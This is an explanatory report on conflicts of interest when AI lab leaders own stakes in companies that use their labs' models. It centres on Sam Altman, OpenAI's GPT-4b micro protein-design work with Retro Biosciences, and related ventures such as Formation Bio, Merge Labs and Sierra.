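# Conflicts of interest when AI labs deploy their models in companies their leaders own

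## How a lab leader's outside stake creates a conflict of interest

AI labs are companies that develop frontier models, the most capable general AI systems of their time. Some people who run labs also own parts of other companies, and some of those companies use the lab's models, sell to the lab or do research with it. Here, a venture is a company of this kind, either outside the lab or in the same corporate group, in which a leader of the lab holds a stake or a controlling role.

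OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example because Elon Musk sued the company. In May 2026 a lawyer for Musk showed a court in Oakland, California, a list of businesses that had dealt with OpenAI and in which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had invested. The list covered nine companies, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026). Altman rejects Musk's claims and testified that he had stepped out of key discussions with companies he had invested in.

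A lab leader's stake in a company where the lab deploys its models can be a problem even if everyone involved behaves well. Medicine has the most developed explanation of why, because doctors and researchers have long had financial ties to the companies whose products they judge.

### The definition from medicine

The political philosopher Dennis Thompson, in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), described a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, "tends to" unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research (quoted in Spevick, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*, 2003). In 2009 a US Institute of Medicine committee drew on Thompson's work but emphasized risk, defining a conflict as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk"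 of such undue influence on actions as well as judgment (National Academies, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*).

The primary interest is whatever other people trust the professional to protect. For a lab leader, the obvious candidates are the truth of what the lab says about its models and the soundness of its decisions about their dangers. The analogy with medicine is imperfect, because doctors have a licensing board and a settled idea of whose welfare comes first, while a lab leader is a company executive. But lab leaders have claimed a similar duty for themselves. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman says that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves. Outsiders can therefore fairly ask what might lead him to decide otherwise.

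Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favors to friends. The committee regarded most of them as legitimate, within limits. It thought policies reasonably focus on money because money is easier to measure and regulate, not because it corrupts more than ambition does. The US Office of Research Integrity's *RCR Casebook*, a teaching text on research conduct, describes researchers letting such interests take over "knowingly or unknowingly".

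A conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not the secondary interest has influenced anyone, so a leader who decides impeccably still has one. The committee put cases where the interest does distort judgment in a different category, such as scientific misconduct or kickbacks, which calls for different procedures. It disliked the common distinction between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts because the distinction implies that no conflict exists until someone has misbehaved.

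The committee said that outsiders usually can't establish a person's motives, and that a serious attempt would be slow and intrusive. People who are told they have a conflict often reply that money would never sway them and that critics should look at their decisions instead. But many of the people who depend on those decisions can't assess them, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. Many decisions are also close calls, with respectable reasons on either side. These problems apply to labs too, perhaps with more force. Someone reading an announcement about a model's success can't see the attempts that failed, and before release few people outside the lab can examine the model at all.

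### The decisions a stake can affect

A lab leader's outside stake can affect what the lab says a model achieved, what safeguards it decides the model needs, and who gets access to the model, help from the lab's engineers and a good price.

When a lab reports that its model succeeded at a venture its leader has a stake in, the report advertises both companies. Such a report can be too favorable even if every result in it is real. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor et al., 2025) describes how technology companies can publish favorable findings and leave out the rest, or pick the study design most likely to produce the answer they want. In one of its examples, researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook, used a lenient cutoff for statistical significance (a p-value below 0.1) when measuring benefits to users' well-being, while collaborations looking for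 harm to the 2020 US election applied stricter corrections for testing many things at once. One of these collaborations found that leaving the platform cut votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%, with a raw p-value of 0.015. Correction raised the p-value to 0.076, and the researchers treated the effect as not significant, although it would have met the cutoff used for benefits.

Each of those choices is defensible alone, which makes the pattern hard to police. The article presents critics' views, and its example concerns a company's interest in its own product, not an executive's stake in another company. Still, a lab that reports on a venture's experiment has the same latitude, because it chooses the baseline, the measure, and when to publish.

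Safeguards are different because the venture may benefit if the lab weakens them. Suppose a lab's model is good at biology. A filter that refuses risky biological questions will also refuse some questions a drug company needs answered, and a long safety review will delay the company's work. A leader who owns part of that company bears a share of the cost of these precautions, while the benefit, mostly in accidents prevented, goes to everyone else.

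Access is the most ordinary of these decisions and the closest to what corporate lawyers already worry about. The lab can give a venture a model before the venture's rivals get it, lend the venture engineers, or charge it less. The lab can also help the venture without any contract between them, by declining to serve a competitor. *The Agency Costs of Controlling Shareholders* (Bebchuk, 2018) argues that a controlling shareholder who owns other businesses, especially in related industries, has both motive and opportunity to divert value from one business to another, and can do so without a transaction between them.

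### The arithmetic of two stakes

Suppose a leader owns a share *x* of the lab and a share *y* of the venture, and value *V* moves from the lab to the venture. *V* might be a discount, or a team of engineers on loan, and it is net of whatever the lab gets back. The leader loses *xV* as an owner of the lab and gains *yV* as an owner of the venture, so

gain = (*y* − *x*)*V*.

If a lab's leader owns 2% of the lab and 20% of another company, a deal that shifts $100 million in value from the lab to that company benefits the leader at the lab's expense. The leader loses $2 million through the lab stake but gains $20 million through the company stake, a net gain of $18 million. The lab's other owners lose $98 million.

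If *x* is zero, the gain is the full $20 million, because the leader bears no personal share of the loss when the lab gives something away. Having no stake in the lab does remove the temptation to inflate the lab's own value, but it is weaker evidence of disinterest than people tend to assume. Altman is close to this case. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026) reports that he has no direct equity in OpenAI, only a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" through an old investment in the startup funder Y Combinator. Altman now calls going without equity a mistake and says it destroyed trust. *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (WTOP, 2026) gives the company's value as $852 billion, which makes *x* about 3.5% for the president, Greg Brockman. Someone with that much of the lab and 20% of a venture would gain $16.5 million from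 the same transfer.

The leader can profit even if the transfer wastes much of the value. If the venture can't make full use of the engineers and half the value is lost, the leader still gains $10 million and loses $2 million, while the two companies together lose $50 million. With these shares, the leader profits as long as more than a tenth of the value reaches the venture.

When people who control several companies act on this incentive by moving profit to the ones in which they have a larger claim, economists call it tunneling. In *Ferreting Out Tunneling* (2002), Bertrand, Mehta and Mullainathan looked for it in Indian business groups, where one family often controls several companies but has a large claim on the profits of only a few. They tested how each company's profits responded to good and bad years in its own industry and in those of the group's other companies. If a good year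 should add 100 dollars to the profit of a company in which the family has a small claim, and the family is tunneling, the company will report less than 100 dollars of extra profit, and some of the difference will show up in a company where the family's claim is larger. Extra profit in the large-claim company should not show up in the small-claim one. They found this pattern in data from 1989 to 1999. More than a quarter of each extra rupee of profit in the small-claim companies seemed to disappear through miscellaneous and one-off items in the accounts, while operating profits alone showed no sign of tunneling.

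That rate is a poor guide to AI labs. The Indian families controlled the companies at both ends of the transfers, in a country where enforcement was weak, whereas a lab leader answers to a board and may be only a minority investor in the venture. However, *Tunneling Directs Profits to Controlling Shareholders*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, describes work by Simon Johnson and three colleagues, who found that such diversion can be substantial in developed countries too. The detail about miscellaneous items also seems relevant, since an outsider would likewise struggle to find early access and borrowed engineers in a set of accounts.

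The formula doesn't show what price would be fair. If the venture pays a fair price, *V* is zero and so is the leader's gain, but six months with a model nobody else can use has no market price. Somebody has to judge what is fair, which brings back the conflict of interest. The formula also includes only money. A leader without shares in the lab still has a job, a reputation and considerable power that depend on its success, and these may well matter more than a few million dollars.

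### When an announcement is enough

A leader can also profit without taking anything from the lab. Reuters put Altman's stake in Retro Biosciences, an anti-aging company that has worked with OpenAI, at $258 million at the end of 2025. If an announcement raised a company's value by 10%, a stake of that size would gain $25.8 million. The lab would lose nothing and might gain, so its other owners would have no reason to complain.

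The 10% is an assumption, but announcements by OpenAI do move prices. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Fast Becoming a Whale in Stock Market It Has Shunned* (2025) reports that shares in the online retailers Shopify and Etsy soared after OpenAI unveiled a way to buy things inside ChatGPT. Around the same time, a blog post about tools OpenAI was using internally unsettled software stocks such as Atlassian. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, rose 78.3% in one session after announcing a partnership with OpenAI, according to Barchart's *Why Getty Images (GETY) Stock Is Up Today*, though the deal also gave Getty a new outlet for its pictures. In *OpenAI's technological announcements*, Chou, Chen and He ran an event study, which measures how far shares depart from their expected returns around a piece of news. They found that AI-related stocks in Taiwan did better than matched firms around OpenAI's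 technology announcements, and that the gap was wider over longer periods.

Good news ought to raise prices, so none of this suggests that the announcements were false. But the price responds to what investors believe, so an overstated claim raises it as much as an accurate one until somebody checks. A leader who holds the stake for many years will bear the loss when the price corrects, but one who sells earlier won't. A private venture that raises money before the correction also keeps the money. Private ventures have no daily share price, so outsiders usually can't see how an announcement affected their value until the next funding round, if then.

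The US House Oversight Committee (2026) raised a related concern in a letter to Altman that May. It is investigating whether investments of nonprofit money artificially inflate the value of companies in which an executive holds an interest. The committee has made no finding so far.

The $25.8 million is well under 1% of Altman's wealth, which Reuters, citing Forbes, puts at $4 billion. The Institute of Medicine's committee thought that a larger interest is more likely to sway people, and that the amount should generally be compared with what is typical for people in the same position. But it also cited research suggesting that small gifts influence doctors, and it judged severity by other factors too: how long and close the relationship is, how much discretion the person has, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent reviews it. The head of a frontier lab has, almost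 by definition, wide discretion and makes decisions that affect many people, so independent review is the factor with the most room for change.

### Why labs and ventures work together anyway

There is a real case for these partnerships. The Institute of Medicine's 2009 report opens by acknowledging that patients and the public benefit when researchers collaborate with companies. A lab can train a model to design molecules, but someone has to make and test them. The venture's scientists know which problems are worth solving and which results are too good to be true, and the lab's engineers know where the model tends to fail, so each side learns things from the other that it could hardly buy.

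Another benefit is speed, because a leader who has known the venture's founders for years can probably start a project while a stranger would still be negotiating over confidentiality. Bertrand and colleagues found evidence of tunneling, but they allowed that linked companies may also save on transaction costs and benefit from one another's reputations. A young venture whose investor believes in an untested tool may also be glad to be the first to base a research program on it, while an established drug company has little reason to do so.

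A lab leader who invests in a venture may sincerely believe in it. Goshen and Hamdani's *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* argues that entrepreneurs value control mainly because it lets them pursue a strategy they think will succeed, not because it lets them take from other shareholders. This probably describes many founders. On that view, a leader who invests in a venture and then deploys the lab's models there is acting on the same belief both times. But sincerity is not much of a safeguard, because someone already convinced that the venture will succeed is poorly placed to notice that the model's contribution was modest.

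Strict rules also have drawbacks. Thompson and Archon Fung have warned that overzealous policies can discredit legitimate ones. Harvard's Ash Center recounts their example of an education economist. The rules kept her away from federal policy on student loans because she was still paying off her own, as tens of millions of Americans are. The Institute of Medicine's committee also allowed exceptions. For example, a medical center might let a scientist who holds the patent on a discovery help design an early trial if the work can't be done safely without that person.

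The exception depends on whether the project needs the conflicted person, and in what role. Most of the benefits of a partnership come from the two companies' staff working together, and would remain if someone other than the leader set the terms and wrote up the results, but benefits that depend on personal trust might be lost.

Four measures are commonly used to manage such conflicts. Disclosure means revealing the interest behind a judgment to the people who rely on that judgment. Recusal means withdrawing from a decision in which one has an interest, while keeping the interest. Divestment means selling or giving up the stake, which sets *y* to zero. Independent evaluation means testing by people whom the tested party does not choose or direct and cannot punish for the result.

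## A case in detail: OpenAI's protein model and Retro Biosciences

In August 2025 OpenAI announced that one of its models had redesigned two proteins that help turn adult cells into stem cells, and that the new versions far outperformed the natural ones. The laboratory work took place at Retro Biosciences, the anti-aging company in which Altman has a large stake. The announcement, *Accelerating life sciences research* (2025), gives enough detail for a reader to check parts of the claim and to identify fairly precisely what information is missing to check the rest.

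### The proteins and the model

Most cells in an adult body do one job for life. Shinya Yamanaka won a Nobel Prize in 2012 for discovering that four proteins can return a cell to a state from which it can become almost any tissue. Biologists call the resulting cells induced pluripotent stem cells. The proteins, OCT4, SOX2, KLF4 and MYC, are known as the Yamanaka factors. Retro hopes to use them to make young replacement cells for the blood and the brain.

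According to OpenAI, the natural factors usually convert fewer than 0.1% of treated cells, the process can take three weeks or more, and cells from old or sick donors do even worse. Improving the factors is hard because SOX2 is a chain of 317 amino acids and KLF4 a chain of 513, with 20 options at each position. Researchers who change a few positions at a time can test only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Large parts of both proteins also have no fixed shape, so methods that start from a protein's structure don't help much.

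OpenAI built GPT-4b micro from a scaled-down version of GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model. It trained this version further on a dataset of mostly protein sequences, plus text about biology and three-dimensional structures converted into a form the model could read. Much of the data paired a sequence with context, such as a written description of the protein, its evolutionary relatives, or proteins that interact with it. This lets a scientist give the model similar context and ask for a matching sequence. A January 2025 MIT Technology Review article, quoted at length in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Created an AI Model For Longevity Science*, reports that Retro's team used something close to few-shot prompting, in which the user shows the model several worked examples and then an unfinished one.

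OpenAI also scored the model on computer benchmarks during development, but warns that these often have limited value for proteins because a better score may not mean a more useful molecule. The evidence for GPT-4b micro's usefulness comes from experiments in Retro's laboratory.

### The two screens

Retro's scientists built a platform for testing candidate proteins on human fibroblasts, which are cells from skin and connective tissue. They gave the cells a set of reprogramming factors that included the candidate, and later measured what share of the cells showed molecular markers that appear as a cell turns into a stem cell. SSEA-4 appears early, and TRA-1-60 and NANOG appear late. The team tried the platform on the natural factors and on SOX2 variants that its scientists had designed by hand, and then asked the model for new SOX2 designs.

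More than 30% of the model's designs outperformed natural SOX2, although they differed from it by an average of more than 100 amino acids, about a third of the protein. OpenAI notes that traditional screens typically have hit rates below 10%. The result is impressive because random changes on that scale would almost certainly break a protein.

The comparison is loose, though. The 10% figure comes from other groups' screens, which used their own methods. Retro counted a design as a hit if it produced markers at a higher rate than the baseline, but the post doesn't specify how much higher. It also omits the number of SOX2 designs in the screen, which determines how precise the hit rate is. If 3 of 10 designs were hits, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 7% to 65%, which overlaps with the traditional range. If 30 of 100 were hits, it would run from about 21% to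 40%.

The record is better for KLF4. Fourteen designs were hits, a rate of "nearly 50%", so Retro must have tested around 30. In an earlier attempt, experts changed one amino acid at a time and got one hit out of 19. If anything, the hit rate understates how good the KLF4 designs were, because they had to beat the best cocktails from the SOX2 screen, while the SOX2 designs had to beat only the natural factors.

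Retro then combined its best SOX2 and KLF4 designs. In three independent experiments, the combination sharply increased both early and late markers, and the late ones appeared several days sooner than with the natural factors. OpenAI describes the improvement as more than 50-fold.

### What 50-fold could mean

The text of the post doesn't give the two numbers behind the 50-fold improvement, the marker used, or the day it was measured. The ratio would be 50 if 5% of cells showed the marker with the redesigned factors and 0.1% with the natural ones, but also if the figures were 1% and 0.02%. Out of 100,000 treated cells, the redesigned factors would yield 5,000 promising cells in the first case and 1,000 in the second, a difference that would matter to anyone planning to manufacture a therapy.

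At day 10 the researchers detected no late markers in the cells that received the natural factors, so the fold increase in those markers can't be calculated directly. The companies could have substituted the smallest share the instrument can detect, but then the ratio would depend partly on the instrument. For example, a result of 5% would be 50 times a detection limit of 0.1%, but 250 times a limit of 0.02%. The 50-fold figure may instead come from the early marker or from another day. Any of these choices could be reasonable, but a reader can't tell which one the companies made.

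Day 10 is also early, less than halfway through the process if the natural factors need three weeks or more. Suppose the redesigned factors bring 5% of cells to a late marker by day 10 and the natural ones bring 0.1%. If the natural figure rises to 1% by day 25 while the redesigned figure stays at 5%, the advantage falls from 50-fold to fivefold. Speed is valuable, since long culture gives cells more time to pick up damage, but bringing cells to the marker sooner is different from bringing more of them to it. MIT Technology Review's January article conflated the two when it described the new factors as more than 50 times "as effective", though it added that this was according to preliminary measures.

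OpenAI compared its model's designs with natural SOX2, which was not the best version available. *Highly cooperative chimeric super-SOX induces naive pluripotency across species* (MacCarthy, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had already described SOX2-17, a hybrid made by swapping pieces of a related protein, SOX17, into SOX2. In human fibroblasts, SOX2-17 gave 56 times as many colonies with the late marker TRA-1-60 as natural SOX2 did (8.9% against 0.16%). OpenAI's post mentions earlier work on hybrid SOX proteins only to point out how little they differ from natural ones. It doesn't show whether the model's designs work better than those hybrids, only that they differ more from natural proteins.

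SOX2-17 makes OpenAI's figure both easier to believe and less remarkable, because people had already achieved a gain of that size by changing one factor, and Retro changed two. *Induced pluripotent stem cell reprogramming*, a 2026 review of the field by Chen, Zuo and colleagues, cites another precedent, an older human-designed set of factors that was about 100 times as efficient as its natural counterpart. These numbers can't be used to rank the proteins, because fold changes depend so much on the conditions. In one of MacCarthy and colleagues' mouse experiments, the hybrid's advantage ranged from 10-fold to 200-fold depending on the quality of the starting cells.

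There is no evidence that OpenAI or Retro picked the most flattering measure, but an outsider would need the full list of markers, days and comparisons to rule it out.

### The repeats

OpenAI reports that the finding held up across donors, cell types and delivery methods. The team used messenger RNA instead of viruses to deliver the factors, and replaced the fibroblasts with mesenchymal stromal cells, another kind of connective-tissue cell, from three donors over 50. Within seven days, more than 30% of the cells showed both SSEA-4 and TRA-1-60. The team grew several stable lines from these cells, found that their chromosomes were normal, and confirmed that the cells could develop into all three basic tissue layers of an embryo.

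These are the right things to check, because a marker only suggests that a cell is becoming a stem cell, whereas a stable line that can form every germ layer shows that it has become one. The repeats make it much less likely that the original result was peculiar to one batch of cells, and they are probably the best evidence in the post. They don't support the 50-fold figure, however, because the post includes no result for the natural factors under the same conditions. OpenAI reports that the new lines did consistently better than conventional ones from contract research companies, but gives no numbers.

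The people who ran the repeats also had a stake in the result. The post's credits list Retro's founder and chief executive, Joe Betts-LaCroix, among the project's leaders. In *Joe Betts-LaCroix on Retro Bio and Its Recent AI Advancement*, an interview that lifespan.io published the following month, he recalls that the proteins almost seemed too good to be true, so the company put them through "every metric we could think of" and they seemed perfect. A careful scientist would do the same, but outsiders have seen results for only some of those metrics.

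### The DNA-repair result

The post also claims that the redesigned factors help cells repair their DNA better than the natural ones do. This matters because DNA damage is a hallmark of aging, while making stem cells in a dish is not in itself a treatment for aging. Months before this result came out, Daniel Ives of the biotech company Shift Bioscience had objected to the label "longevity model". Ottsjo's newsletter reports the objection and suggests that "pluripotency model" would be more accurate. The DNA-repair result is the post's main answer to that kind of doubt, but its statistics are weak.

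The researchers treated fibroblasts with doxorubicin, a drug that breaks DNA, and then gave them one of several sets of proteins. A fluorescent stain showed how many breaks remained. Two redesigned cocktails, RS4 and RS5, went up against the natural factors and against a fluorescent protein that does no reprogramming. The post reports three p-values, each of which is the probability of seeing a gap at least that large if there were no real difference:

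- RS4 against the fluorescent protein, 0.03
- RS5 against the fluorescent protein, 0.01
- RS4 against the natural factors, 0.04

All three p-values are below the usual cutoff of 0.05. But three independent tests at that cutoff have about a 14% chance of producing at least one false positive, because 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the cutoff by the number of tests, giving 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.017. Only the result with a p-value of 0.01 meets this stricter cutoff, and it shows that RS5 beat a protein that does no reprogramming. The comparison relevant to OpenAI's claim, between a redesigned cocktail and the natural factors, has a p-value of 0.04 and does not meet it.

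Bonferroni is strict, and some statisticians would prefer the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive findings. With three tests, it would keep all three results. But two cocktails and two controls make four possible comparisons, and the one between RS5 and the natural factors is missing. If its p-value was above 0.05, Benjamini-Hochberg would also keep only the 0.01 result. The post doesn't give the number of samples or name the statistical test either. The redesigned factors may well improve DNA repair, but the evidence for this is weak, and much weaker than the evidence for the stem cell claim.

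### Why nobody outside can repeat the work yet

OpenAI says it published the post to make the findings "discoverable and replicable". But the post leaves out the amino-acid sequences of the winning designs, which another laboratory would need to make the proteins. Nor can that laboratory use the model to generate them, because GPT-4b micro is not broadly available. MacCarthy and colleagues, by contrast, printed the key sequences of their hybrid, so any competent laboratory could build it.

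As of December 2026, no paper, dataset or sequences from the project seem to have been published, and no outside laboratory seems to have reported repeating the work. The sections on engineered factors and AI in Chen and colleagues' review, published a year after OpenAI's post, don't mention Retro or GPT-4b micro. This omission means little, because the section on engineered factors also leaves out SOX2-17, which appeared in a leading journal.

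There are ordinary commercial reasons for withholding the sequences. In the lifespan.io interview, Betts-LaCroix says that the new factors are part of Retro's latest filing with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), for a product the company wants to take into trials. The filing is good evidence that Retro believes in the proteins, since it would be unlikely to build a product on them otherwise. It may also put data in front of regulators whose job is to be skeptical, but such filings are normally confidential. A patent application would be more useful to outsiders, since patent applications usually become public after 18 months.

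Retro could keep the sequences secret and still allow a check by sending coded samples to an independent laboratory. The laboratory could compare them with natural SOX2 and SOX2-17 without being told what they contained.

### The note at the end

The post describes Retro near the top as a longevity biotech startup but doesn't mention Altman there. It discloses his interest at the bottom, below the credits and thanks, in a three-sentence note. One sentence explains that the model is for research. The other two are "Sam Altman is an investor in Retro Biosciences" and "OpenAI's research team formed the collaboration."

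This disclosure is accurate as far as anyone knows, but "investor" could describe someone who put in $10,000. Altman put in $180 million, which was all of Retro's first funding round according to Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial*. Contrary Research, an investment firm's research arm, adds that Altman suggested that Betts-LaCroix start the company. A good disclosure lets readers judge how large and how close an interest is, but the note gives no amount or history.

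The sentence about the research team is presumably meant to reassure readers that Altman didn't arrange the deal. MIT Technology Review had earlier reported that the project began when Retro approached OpenAI, and that the link-up "did not happen by chance", since Altman had funded Retro. Both accounts can be true, because Retro may have made the approach and the research team may have agreed to it on the merits. The note doesn't cover whether Altman knew of the project, approved the staff and computing power for it, or had a say in how OpenAI announced it. Nor does it mention any recusal, though Altman later testified that he had stepped out of key discussions with companies in the portfolio. The research team also works for the chief executive, so its members can hardly be indifferent to a project that might make or lose him a great deal of money.

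OpenAI said that no money changed hands, according to the article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation as *OpenAI has created an AI model for longevity science* (2025). That rules out an inflated payment to Retro, but the companies still exchanged things of value. OpenAI supplied a custom model and the people to build it, while Retro supplied laboratory work and expertise that OpenAI lacked. The exchange may have been fair, or even favored OpenAI, but outsiders have no price to judge it by. The post also doesn't state who owns the designs.

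### Retro since the announcement

The same passage pointed out that Retro's association with Altman and OpenAI could help it hire people and raise funds, and noted that Betts-LaCroix did not answer questions about whether the company was raising money. A week later Fortune (2025) reported that Retro was raising $1 billion, partly from Altman, to pay for trials of three drugs. Large funding rounds take months to prepare, so the timing doesn't show that anyone planned the publicity around the fundraising. Still, the 50-fold claim circulated for seven months of fundraising before OpenAI published the details, although Retro may have shown investors its data in private.

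On May 22 Retro Biosciences (2026) announced the "initial close" of a funding round led by 4P Capital, at a valuation of $1.8 billion before the new money. It didn't disclose how much it had raised, so outsiders don't know how close it came to the billion. The statement lists AI-based protein engineering among Retro's programs but doesn't mention OpenAI or Altman. It is unknown whether the work with OpenAI raised the valuation.

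Altman's stake is nearly as hard to work out. The $258 million Reuters reported would be about 14% of a company worth $1.8 billion, but the $258 million is for the end of 2025, before the round closed, and may be based on a different valuation. The difference between $180 million and $258 million isn't necessarily profit either, because Altman may have added money in between.

Retro has made clinical progress, but that progress has little to do with GPT-4b micro. In late 2025 the company gave the first volunteer a dose of RTR242, a drug meant to restart the process by which cells clear out their waste, with Alzheimer's disease as a possible first use. Longevity.Technology describes a randomized, placebo-controlled trial in healthy people in Adelaide, Australia, and *Retro Biosciences*, a company profile on lifespan.io, gives its registry number, ACTRN12625001274460. RTR242 is a conventional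 small molecule, not one of the proteins the model designed. News coverage tends to describe the trial and the AI work together, so a hurried reader could easily credit the trial to the AI work.

Retro planned further first-in-human studies for 2026 and 2027, and some may involve cells made with the new factors. Betts-LaCroix expects the safest use of the factors to be on cells outside the body. The model changed up to 80% of the sequence in some designs, and a patient's immune system might attack such unfamiliar proteins. Betts-LaCroix estimates that at least 80% of clinical trials fail.

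### What an outsider can and cannot check

| Subject | Public | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4b micro | How OpenAI trained it and how Retro prompted it | The model itself |
| SOX2 designs, over 30% hits | The definition of a hit and the average number of changes | The sequences, the number tested and the margin of each win |
| KLF4 designs, nearly 50% hits | 14 hits, which implies about 30 tests | The sequences and individual scores |
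| Over 50-fold higher marker expression | A similar gain for SOX2-17, with sequences, in MacCarthy and colleagues' paper | The marker, day and percentages behind the ratio, and any direct comparison with SOX2-17 |
| Better DNA repair | Three p-values, of which one survives a Bonferroni correction | Sample sizes and the comparison of RS5 with the natural factors |
| Repeats in other cells | Cell types, delivery method and number of donors | Results for the natural factors under the same conditions |
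| Altman's interest | That he is an investor, with $180 million put in and a reported value of $258 million | His percentage and any part he played in the project |
| The deal | That no money changed hands, according to OpenAI | Its terms and who owns the designs |
| Retro's fundraising | The $1.8 billion valuation and the lead investor | The amount raised and any effect of the work with OpenAI |
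| Retro's trials | The registry entry for RTR242 | The FDA filing that includes the redesigned factors |

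## Other companies where leaders' stakes and lab models meet

Altman is an investor in Retro. In other cases, a lab's leader founded, runs or fully controls the company, which changes what the leader stands to gain and how outsiders find out about it.

### The nine companies on the court list

The list shown in the Oakland court covers companies that had done business with OpenAI, which could mean buying from it or selling to it. Altman has a reason to want OpenAI's models to look good if a company builds on them, and a reason to want OpenAI to pay well if the company is a supplier. Reuters reported the values below from the list, and the last column is based on the companies' public dealings.

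| Company | Altman's stake at the end of 2025 | Dealings with OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Retro Biosciences (anti-aging drugs) | $258 million | Uses a custom model |
| Formation Bio (drug development) | Not reported | Builds software with OpenAI |
| Humane (wearable AI device) | Not reported | Used OpenAI's models until the device failed |
| Stripe (payments) | $633 million | Uses the models and processes OpenAI's payments |
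| Reddit (online forum) | Sold | Uses the models and supplies content |
| Software Applications (AI assistant for Mac computers) | Not reported | OpenAI bought the company in October 2025 |
| Helion (fusion power) | $1.7 billion | Agreed to supply electricity in the future |
| Cerebras (chips) | $3.2 million | Sells computing power |
| Lattice, legally Degree (personnel software) | Not reported | Direction unclear |

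The reported values total about $2.6 billion. Roughly two-thirds of that is in Helion, a supplier, so the main worry there is the price OpenAI pays.

The size of a stake is a poor guide to how much its owner could gain from a claim about a model's capabilities. Altman's stake in Stripe is more than twice his stake in Retro, but investors value Stripe at over $100 billion for its payments business, and news about an OpenAI model would hardly change that valuation. Retro is a young company without a product on the market, so a striking result could greatly affect its value.

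Humane, by contrast, sold its device to the public, so customers could judge it for themselves. Altman was one of the company's main backers and the device used OpenAI's models, but reviewers who bought it in 2024 reported that it was slow and unreliable. The following February, HP agreed to buy most of Humane's assets for $116 million, and Humane stopped selling the device.

OpenAI gave a better disclosure when it bought Software Applications than it had for Retro two months earlier. It disclosed that a fund associated with Altman had a passive investment in the company, named the executives who had led the purchase, and said that independent board committees had approved it. It did not give an amount.

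### Formation Bio and a partner with its own interest

Altman backed Formation Bio in 2021, when its name was TrialSpark. In May 2024 the company announced a partnership with OpenAI and the French drug company Sanofi. Sanofi would provide proprietary data, OpenAI its models and expertise, and Formation Bio its engineers and drug development platform, according to the trade publication Drug Discovery and Development. The announcement, as carried in BioPharma Boardroom's *Sanofi, Formation Bio, and OpenAI Forge Pioneering Partnership to Transform Drug Development* (2024), called this the first collaboration of its kind in the industry.

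The first product came that November. Formation Bio's *Introducing Muse* (2024) presents Muse as a "first of its kind" tool for finding patients for clinical trials, which is often slow and expensive. A drug company would want to know how many weeks Muse saves, not just that it is new. Sanofi could measure this by using Muse at randomly chosen trial sites and its usual methods at the others. No such comparison seems to be public.

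Sanofi's involvement is some evidence that the tool is useful, since a large drug company has little reason to slow its own trials to please Altman. But Sanofi also invested in Formation Bio, joining a $372 million funding round a month after the partnership began, so it isn't a disinterested customer.

OpenAI may take a direct financial interest in work like this. In Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI May Back Firms Using AI for Drug Discovery* (2026), Altman suggested that OpenAI could cover the cost of a drug company's use of its models and "get some royalty" from the discoveries, though he said it had no such partnerships at the time. A royalty would give OpenAI's other owners a share of any success, which would weaken the incentive to undercharge for the model. It would also give the whole lab a reason to overstate the model's contribution.

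### Merge Labs, a company Altman co-founded

Merge Labs wants to connect brains to computers without putting implants into brain tissue. TechInformed reports that the company plans to use ultrasound, and to use molecules instead of electrodes. OpenAI invested in the company's first funding round in January 2026. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI also promises to collaborate on "scientific foundation models" (large models trained on scientific data) "and other frontier tools" to speed up work in bioengineering, neuroscience and device design.

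The announcement's second-to-last paragraph names Altman as one of several co-founders, "in a personal capacity". It doesn't mention that he is OpenAI's chief executive, though most readers will know. The phrase presumably means that he isn't acting for OpenAI at Merge, and that creates the conflict. If he had joined Merge as OpenAI's representative and held the shares on its behalf, his separate interest would have been much smaller. Another co-founder, Alex Blania, runs Tools for Humanity, which Altman also co-founded.

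The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs, a brain-computer interface startup* puts the funding round at $252 million and notes that the size of OpenAI's contribution is unknown. TechInformed gives a reported valuation of about $850 million. Altman's share of the company isn't public, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't identify who approved the investment.

An investment can move value to a founder even though the money goes to the company. Suppose a venture is really worth $400 million, but new investors put in $252 million on terms that value it at $600 million before their money arrives. They get 252/852, or about 30%, of a company now worth $652 million. Their shares are worth about $193 million, so they lose about $59 million to the earlier owners. A founder with a quarter of the earlier shares would gain nearly $15 million.

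Nothing suggests that OpenAI overpaid. Other investors joined the round, presumably at a similar price, and they had no reason to enrich Altman. This is only partly reassuring, because they may have been willing to pay more for a company that had help from OpenAI's models and engineers. The price would then include the value of that help, and part of that value would belong to Altman.

Merge has no results to check yet. It has published no timeline for clinical trials and plans to "think in decades rather than years". Now is probably the best time to agree on how to test the models' contribution, because nobody yet knows which measure would make them look best.

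### Sierra and the chair of OpenAI's board

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, is also co-founder and chief executive of Sierra, which builds AI customer service agents for other companies. Sierra uses models from several labs, including OpenAI, and investors valued it at $10 billion in September 2025. The size of Taylor's stake isn't public, but it is probably large because he co-founded the company.

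Taylor doesn't run OpenAI, so he has less say than Altman over who gets early access to a model or what an announcement claims. But as chair, he can see what the lab is planning. Sierra's competitors, which buy from the same labs, would like to know in advance when OpenAI will cut a price or launch its own customer service product. Taylor's interest in Sierra can also conflict with OpenAI's interests, because a better OpenAI product for businesses might hurt Sierra.

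OpenAI's board has to decide whether deals with Altman's companies are fair, and its chair, Taylor, also has an outside company of his own. This makes it more important that directors without such ties handle these decisions. It doesn't disqualify Taylor, and a board made up only of people without business interests would probably know too little about business.

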